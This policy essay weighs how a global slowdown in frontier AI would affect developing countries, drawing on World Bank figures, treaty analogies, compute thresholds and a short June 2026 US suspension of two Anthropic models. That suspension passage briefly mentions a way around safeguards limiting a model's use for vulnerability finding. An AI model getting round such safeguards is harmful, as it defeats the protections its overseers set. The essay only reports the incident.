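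The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) offers the best broad evidence on what developing countries stand to gain from AI. The bank argues that these countries do not need to build "trillion-dollar, all-purpose models" and should start by adapting existing tools to local languages and needs, which it expects to bring the largest benefits. Many of the gains it already sees in public services come from predictive algorithms, such as those that forecast the weather to help farmers decide when to plant. A slowdown in frontier research would hardly affect these gains.

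The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, called AI a "lifeline" for developing economies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet took 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

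The World Bank expects AI to meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026). If the people in those jobs produced an average amount and became a fifth more productive, national output would eventually rise by about 3%. Roughly estimated, delaying the whole gain by a year would then cost about 3% of a single year's output. If only a third of the gain needed better models than today's, the delay would cost about 1%. Losing AI altogether would cost about 3% every year.

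The fifth is only an assumption, and the estimate leaves out anything AI might discover. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay could lead to many deaths. Malaria alone kills around 600,000 people a year, nearly all in Africa. He argues that progress would still seem fast under his plan, but his hopes for medicine are the strongest reason to think a slowdown would hurt poor countries.

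Slower research could also delay cheap models, because companies often learn to reproduce the best earlier results at a much lower price. A clinic that could never afford a frontier model may still depend on advances that frontier models made a few years earlier.

For now, though, many poor countries face obstacles to using AI that are unrelated to frontier research. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a South Centre research paper, cites UN figures showing that only 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 94% in rich ones. Closing the world's digital divide by 2030 would cost $2.6 to $2.8 trillion. According to the World Bank, in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026), the gains from AI also depend on electricity, internet access, data, skills and working institutions. A year's delay in frontier research matters less to a country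 that would need several years to provide these.

### When access to Anthropic's models stopped

A country can lose access to AI even if research doesn't slow. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, including Americans.

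According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), after 18 days.

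The order covered French and Japanese users as well as Indian ones, so it was not aimed at poor countries, and it was not part of any slowdown. The interruption was short and older models kept running, so it probably did little economic harm. But foreign users learned that a decision in Washington could cut them off immediately, however they had behaved.

In India, the reaction focused on dependence on foreign AI. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reported calls to adopt open-source models and proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year to build Indian AI. Singh (2026), in *The Anthropic Suspension*, also treated the shutdown as a reason to rely less on foreign platforms. The proposed fund would be less than 2% of what private investors put into American AI in 2025, which is too little to bring India to the frontier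 soon, though it might pay for good models in Indian languages.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer more protection against this kind of cutoff. An Indian company that already has a copy can keep using it whatever the American government decides. Qi quotes JPMorgan's view that recent Chinese open-weight models came close to the best American models and were much cheaper to run. This helps explain why the South Centre asked for open-source AI and why Xi could present it as a gift.

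The details of a slowdown matter more to most developing countries than its speed. An agreement that delayed new training runs but left existing models available would affect them fairly little. One that stopped companies from publishing model weights, or allowed governments to restrict use by nationality, could take away tools these countries already depend on. Advocates of pacing say they do not want to stop companies from publishing weights. Willison quotes a statement that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", although the statement also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. After June, foreign governments are likely to want such assurances in writing from Washington as well.

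### The danger of AI that moves too fast

Some writers think rapid AI progress threatens poorer countries more than a slowdown would. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* assumes that AI will keep advancing, perhaps faster and faster, that American developers will collect most of the profits, and that AI will come to dominate the economy and relations between states. If so, it argues, any country without its own frontier AI could permanently lose its ability to compete and bargain. A slowdown would then give most of the world time to find another source of strength. Open models that stay close to the frontier would weaken the assumption about American profits, on which this conclusion partly depends.

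A more immediate danger is to services sold over the internet. India earns around $200 billion a year from exporting software and related services. The Philippines earns about $38 billion, roughly 8% of its national income, from call centres and other outsourced office work, which employ more than 1.5 million people. These industries gave both countries a way to grow without building as many factories as China did. AI can already write code and answer customers, so it could take that option away from countries such as Kenya that hope to follow.

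Roy reports a World Bank finding that jobs in rich countries are over three times as likely as jobs in poorer countries to be exposed to automation by generative AI. One reason is that so many people in poorer countries farm or sell goods in markets. That comparison is a bad guide to the risk for a country that earns its foreign currency from office work. If the Philippines lost a quarter of its outsourcing income, it would lose about 2% of its national income a year, and AI would have to add that much elsewhere to make up for it.

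Call-centre workers could adjust to such a change more easily if it came slowly. Over 15 years, many would retire or move to other jobs, and new workers could train for something else, whereas over three years most would have to find other work at the same time.

However, slowing the frontier might not give them much of that time. Companies can already replace many of these workers with existing models, and a slowdown would not stop them. The World Bank thinks poor countries can do without frontier models mainly because existing ones are already useful, but that is also a reason to doubt that a slowdown would protect their service exports. It would mainly protect jobs that today's models cannot do, such as designing complex software.

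## What differentiated duties in an AI slowdown could look like

Governments that wanted developing countries to support an AI slowdown could borrow terms from the climate and ozone treaties. They could exempt smaller developers, give poorer countries extra time, let each country set its own limits, guarantee access to existing models, or pay countries for what they lose. Exemptions are harder to grant for AI than for carbon dioxide, because one exempt developer could build a model that everyone else had agreed not to.

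### Why one exempt developer matters more than one exempt emitter

Warming depends on the total of all countries' emissions, so a few more gas plants in a poor country would barely change it, and every cut elsewhere would still help. Many advocates of slowing AI fear a model so capable that people lose control of it, and that danger depends on the most capable model anywhere. If nine countries stop at 100 on some scale of ability and a tenth goes on to 150, everyone still faces the risks of a model at 150, only somewhat later than if the nine had kept going.

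They might not gain much. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group which believes that superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental tasks, would cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods.

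A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose the leaders freeze when their largest models have used ten times as much computing in training as an exempt country's, and that country then quadruples its own figure every year:

Years to catch up = log 10 ÷ log 4 = about 1.7

Better methods would shorten this time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in computing, that amounts to twelvefold progress a year.

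| Leaders' head start in training compute | Catch-up time with more computing only | Catch-up time with better methods too |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 times | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 times | 6.6 years | 3.7 years |

Few countries could pay for this. At constant prices, a developer that starts with a $10 million model would need a $100 billion training run to close a 10,000-fold gap with computing alone. With better methods, the run would cost less than $2 billion after 3.7 years, which a Gulf state could afford. An exemption is therefore safe only if the exempt country cannot reach the dangerous level, or if the exemption ends once it does.

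All this assumes that the main danger begins once AI reaches some high level of ability. Harm from fraud or lost jobs grows more gradually as more people use AI, much as warming grows with emissions. Someone who worries mainly about those harms has less reason to insist that every country stop at the same point.

### Exempting small training runs

Most proposals would exempt small training runs rather than particular countries, measuring a run's size by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations everywhere, require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a 2026 paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher proposes binding duties only for models that took more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations to train and have shown exceptional abilities.

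The costs below assume a common AI chip, the Nvidia H100, performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and renting for $2.50 an hour.

| Operations | What the threshold does | Approximate cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues require approval above this | $7,000 |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues ban runs above this | $700,000 |
| 10²⁶ | Lower end of Stauffacher's range | $70 million |
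| 10²⁷ | Upper end of Stauffacher's range | $700 million |

Stauffacher's threshold would exempt nearly every developer in a poor country. He compares it to the rules that governments agreed on after the 2008 financial crisis, which covered banks large enough to endanger the world economy and left each country to regulate its other banks. The threshold would also avoid the mistake of the Kyoto Protocol, whose list exempted China no matter how much it emitted. A Chinese frontier company would have the same duties as an American one, and an Indian company would take them on once its models became capable enough.

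The limits in the MIRI draft would affect far more people. A Nigerian university that wanted to spend $70,000 to train a model in Hausa and Yoruba would have to report its code and data to an international body. It would then need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre. The draft does allow special permission for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

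The ban would also stop any country without a model above the limit from ever training one. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 such models, and the draft would let their owners keep using them, so American and Chinese companies could go on selling theirs. Of all the terms proposed for AI, this comes closest to List's complaint about Britain. Anyone could still use the models whose weights are already public, which softens the effect. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because better methods will make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable each year.

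A high threshold is a good answer to the loss claim because it takes little from countries that are not near the frontier. It also answers much of the fairness claim, because those who create the danger and have the money would bear most of the duties. The MIRI draft does worse on both claims, and the way it makes decisions would add to suspicion about motives. Its Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, each with a veto. Other members could suggest amendments, but the council could change the treaty without their consent.

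### Extra time, with an end at the ceiling

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. A country that quadrupled its training compute every year would increase it about a millionfold in that time, so a delay that long would not work as a limit. A grace period for AI would have to end when a country's AI systems reached an agreed level of capability, whatever the date.

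Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, includes something like differentiated duties. Under the timetable described in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that many other companies and countries could catch up to near the frontier. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, the agreement starts with those two countries but eventually includes all countries that have major AI programmes or are essential to the chip supply.

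Leaders who let others catch up give strong evidence that they are not seeking a slowdown to protect their advantage, since they are giving it up. But extra time does little for a country that cannot buy chips. Under the MIRI draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another. They could buy chipmaking machines only if every member of the Executive Council agreed. The draft's reason is that a country might build chip factories as a member and then leave.

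Catching up also makes an agreement more fragile. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a leader and a follower six months behind. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas. The follower has less to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

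Time has a similar effect, because both countries keep acquiring chips during a pause. In Gan's example, after two years of pausing, a country that secretly restarted could catch up in less than six months instead of 12. The pause would stop being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring cost half as much, while Plan A's pause is meant to last five years. Gan's figures depend on assumed payoffs, so they aren't a forecast. But they show why a fairer distribution of AI could require more intrusive inspections, including in the countries that had just caught up.

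Extra time would be easier to grant for paperwork. The MIRI draft gives every country 120 days to find and register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of hardware. Giving Malawi a year instead would add very little risk. The climate convention similarly gave developing countries more time for their first reports.

### Letting countries choose their own limits

Under the Paris Agreement, a country that sets itself a weak target adds only its own emissions to the total. Letting each country choose its own ceiling on AI would work badly, because the country with the highest ceiling would determine the danger for everyone. Governments would also be more tempted to do too little, since one that kept training after its rivals had stopped might gain a decisive lead, while one that promises too little on climate saves some money.

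Self-chosen rules make more sense for how people use AI. *AI Diffusion to Low- and Middle Income Countries* (2024) argues that the best speed for adopting AI differs between countries and changes over time. It predicts that worldwide accords to slow both development and adoption will fail, partly because countries' needs differ and companies would resist. It recommends agreements between pairs of countries as a complement. Countries' differing needs are a good reason not to make Kenya and Germany adopt AI at the same pace, but a weaker reason not to limit the few companies that build frontier models.

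Stauffacher would leave each government free to set its own rules on data, content, public purchasing and industrial policy. This protects countries from what they would lose if a safety treaty grew into a general code for AI. Like the Paris approach, it also lets a government choose to take on more duties as its abilities grow.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes closer to common but differentiated responsibilities. It argues that AI governance does not reflect differentiated responsibility, so developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens and have little influence on decisions. It proposes that responsibilities depend on a country's level of development, technical ability and institutions, with the leading developers responsible for assessing and managing frontier models. The conference is a Chinese-led organisation,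 but by that standard China's frontier companies would have some of the heaviest duties, even if China calls itself a developing country in other negotiations.

### The nuclear bargain

Several AI proposals borrow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections. In return, Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits members to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament.

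The treaty has 191 members, and far fewer countries have the bomb than many experts feared in the 1960s. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. The treaty's promise to share peaceful nuclear technology has produced less. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, spends roughly €100 million a year from voluntary contributions on projects such as cancer treatment and better crops. But no low-income country has a working nuclear power station, and the only one in Africa is in South Africa. High costs and small electricity grids explain much of this, but suppliers' restrictions also caused resentment.

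In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming a group to restrict nuclear sales, which many developing countries saw as a retreat from Article IV. In 2008 the same group allowed sales to India, although India had never joined the treaty. Treaty members that had kept their promises could reasonably ask what they had gained by joining.

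Stauffacher reports that many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers under-delivered. He argues that most countries will reject an AI treaty if the leaders seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them", and that access has to be "real, funded, and early".

The United Arab Emirates shows how the bargain can work for a country that can pay. It gave up making its own nuclear fuel, a process that can also produce material for weapons, and bought four reactors from South Korea. The reactors now supply about a quarter of its electricity. Under a comparable AI agreement, a country would give up training models above a limit in exchange for reliable access to good ones.

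The AI proposals focus more on withholding technology from outsiders than on supplying it to members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement that would deny non-members the most advanced chips. The MIRI draft would also normally deny non-members AI chips and the machines for making them. As a last resort, it allows military action against a project to build superintelligence, whether or not the project is in a member country. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a treaty signed by China and the members of NATO, with some weaker developers left outside. A country outside such a treaty would have no formal duty, but it would not really be exempt if it could not buy chips.

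The MIRI draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the United States and China would have to stop too. The NPT let the nuclear powers keep their weapons while they negotiated disarmament, and they still have thousands.

It is unclear whether anyone could enforce such a bargain. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir argues that inspectors can check a nuclear plant far more easily than an AI model, because data, methods, chips and skilled people are spread across the world. He points out that China's largest chipmaker produced advanced chips for Huawei within a year of tighter American controls. MIRI replies that nearly all the best AI processors come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs. Kokotajlo adds that about 99% of the relevant computing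 power is in large data centres that countries could declare. For very large training runs, MIRI and Kokotajlo have the better case today, but their case weakens as training needs fewer chips. Control of the chip supply is also the kind of power that makes poorer countries suspicious.

### Guaranteed access to existing models

A slowdown would take less from developing countries if they could rely on the models that already exist. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things that countries or companies can share to spread the benefits of AI: the resources for building it, access to finished models, or the money it earns. Their paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, suggests that countries with frontier AI companies could offer these benefits in return for compliance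 with safety rules.

The forms of access differ in how far the recipient can depend on them and how much danger they create.

| What a country receives | Can the giver take it back? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, at any time | The owner or its government cuts off the service |
| A model to download and run | No | Users remove the safeguards |
| AI chips | Only with a remote switch or by seizing them | The country trains a model above the ceiling |

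The arrangement that is safest for the giver is the least secure for the recipient, as the American order that shut off two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed. Stauffacher describes another risk from the same month, when attacks on data centres in the Gulf interrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting.

A credible guarantee would therefore have to limit what the giver can do. The agreement could name the models it covers, require several months' notice before a shutdown, and let a joint body decide whether an emergency justified acting sooner. It could also keep copies of the models in regional data centres under international inspection, so that the US or Chinese government could not switch them off alone. None of the proposals contains terms this specific. A stated aim of the MIRI draft is to preserve the benefits of AI, but it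 gives members no right to use a model someone else trained without the owner's consent. In a separate post, MIRI suggests offering members supervised computing power for beneficial uses, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members.

Private ownership makes such promises harder to keep. Governments could pay for sea walls or forests from their own budgets, but they cannot give away Claude or ChatGPT, which belong to companies. They would have to buy access, make it a condition of a licence, or pass a law requiring it. Companies might object that a guarantee would oblige them to run old models at a loss.

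The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) describes several ways to widen access, drawn from a workshop held before India's February 2026 AI summit:

- India could host a shared public service offering data, computing credits and models in many languages.
- Companies could put patents into a common pool or charge poorer users less, as some drug companies have done.
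- Researchers from developing countries could lead a review of AI's harms and benefits there.
- Countries could form groups around a common need, such as reliable electricity or training, without dividing into North and South.

None of these programmes depends on a slowdown, so governments could begin them now. But if governments deliver the same programmes later as the reward for accepting a ceiling, developing countries could object that they were getting nothing new, as they have when existing aid was relabelled as climate aid.

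Dennis and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that benefit sharing may be unnecessary because companies already sell their models almost everywhere. This is partly true of chatbots, which people in most countries can use, but commercial access does not help someone without electricity or an internet connection, and a company can withdraw it at any time. They also warn that powerful countries could use access to pressure weaker ones into unrelated concessions. If that happened, the guarantee of access would increase suspicion about the slowdown rather than reduce it.

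Open models give recipients the most independence, and Stauffacher wants development banks to fund them as public goods. He cites Apertus, a Swiss model whose makers published its weights, data and training method. But a release cannot be undone, so it is suitable only for models that would still be acceptable if someone removed their safeguards. Most tools for translation, teaching or crop advice probably qualify, but the best model for finding weaknesses in software may not.

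Guaranteed access to existing AI tools directly addresses the claim that a slowdown would make developing countries lose out, since the World Bank expects them to get most of their early gains by adapting such tools. It does less to make a slowdown fair if users still pay full price. How much it eases the suspicion that rich countries are protecting their lead depends mostly on whether the tools' owners can withdraw access.

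### Paying for a slowdown

A fund would first have to decide what to pay for. The Multilateral Fund could calculate the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but an AI slowdown has no comparable equipment to price. Much of the loss would come from inventions arriving later than they might have.

Full compensation would be expensive. If a year's delay cost developing countries 1% of one year's output, as in the rough estimate based on the World Bank's figures, those outside China would lose about $200 billion. That is around 70% of what private investors put into American AI in 2025, and about 50 times what donors have paid into the Multilateral Fund since 1991. The estimate could be far too high or too low, and donors would have good reason to dispute it.

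Paying the cost of compliance is more realistic. MIRI warns that monitoring could discourage small countries from joining because it costs them more relative to their income. Kokotajlo's group puts the initial hardware for verification at less than $10 billion worldwide, which the leading countries could afford. The MIRI draft would already charge the regular budget only to Executive Council members. A fund could also pay to move a university's chips to an inspected site and to rent equivalent computing power for it elsewhere. These are identifiable extra costs, like those the Multilateral Fund covers.

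The World Internet Conference proposes development funds, bonds and debt relief for countries that meet targets for building AI skills. It reports that, relative to income per person, graphics chips and similar equipment often cost 10 to 30 times as much in African countries as in rich ones. A fund could take this gap into account when paying for computing power, though Stauffacher points out that donated hardware is useless without electricity, connections and engineers.

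Another possible source is a windfall clause, in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, mention it as one way to share benefits deliberately instead of leaving them to the market. But a slowdown might postpone the windfall, so poor countries would bear the delay before receiving any money, and might never receive it. A small yearly charge on frontier data centres would raise money sooner and would not need a new pledge each time.

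Payments address both the loss and the unfairness, as long as they arrive and do not come out of existing aid. After seeing climate pledges go unpaid, developing countries may want the right to suspend some duties if payment stops. They could delay their reports or stop sharing the cost of inspections, but they would still have to keep to the ceiling, because training a dangerous model would endanger every country, including the one owed the money.

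### What the leaders owe

The case for holding AI's leaders responsible for past development is weaker than the case for holding early emitters responsible for past emissions. Carbon dioxide released in 1950 still takes up part of a limited allowance, but past investment in AI does not, by itself, leave poorer countries with less room to develop their own. Research published by the makers of earlier models may also have helped others catch up.

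Other historical grievances are better founded. Wiaterek and Snoeij write that the idea of sharing AI's benefits seems to ignore the "extractive roots" of its profits. Companies trained models on writing and images from all over the world, usually without paying for them, and employed low-paid workers in countries such as Kenya to label violent and abusive text. These are reasons to compensate particular writers and workers, but they are less useful for working out how much one country owes another, especially since many of the unpaid writers are American or European.

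A better argument bases duties on who is creating the danger now. If governments have to limit AI because a few companies are racing towards something dangerous, those companies and their governments have made the limit necessary, and they can best afford its costs. On this view, the United States and China should pay for inspections and for the harm that delay does elsewhere, even if nobody can calculate a debt for the past. China is included because of its present role at the frontier, so the argument avoids the old dispute about when to start counting emissions.

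### Whether poorer countries can shape the rules

Developing countries may have more influence over these terms than their share of frontier AI suggests. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether the world avoids an AI catastrophe. Some could host supercomputers or cloud data centres that train dangerous models. Others supply workers who rate models' answers during training, or have developers who could adapt open models. As a group, these countries also have long experience shaping international institutions.

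Abungu and colleagues emphasize the stories that developing countries tell about a problem. In climate talks, these countries said that moving away from fossil fuels would hinder growth, which helped justify Kyoto's exemption and, later, India's resistance to phasing out coal. In patent disputes, they said that public health mattered more than intellectual property. In 2001 members of the World Trade Organization declared that patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting health, and they later made it easier for poor countries to import cheap copies of medicines.

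They then consider what might happen if developing countries came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial to their development. As in climate negotiations, governments might demand exemptions from any ceiling, and a few exemptions for countries with enough chips could defeat it. The belief could have this effect even if it were wrong, because governments negotiate according to what they expect to lose.

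The climate analogy is limited because developing countries could have less leverage over an AI treaty. Climate conferences decide by consensus, and no plan to stop warming can succeed without India and China. The United States and China could start an AI treaty without asking most developing countries, and control of the chip supply would let them pressure those that objected. Developing countries would have more influence if the negotiations took place at the UN. Their markets would also give them influence, since India was OpenAI's second-largest market when Wiaterek and Snoeij wrote.

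Developing countries could also take the view that their growth depends on access to useful AI rather than on an endless race at the frontier. The World Bank's advice and the South Centre's requests are already broadly in line with this view. An agreement could grant much of this access without raising the limit on frontier AI for anyone.
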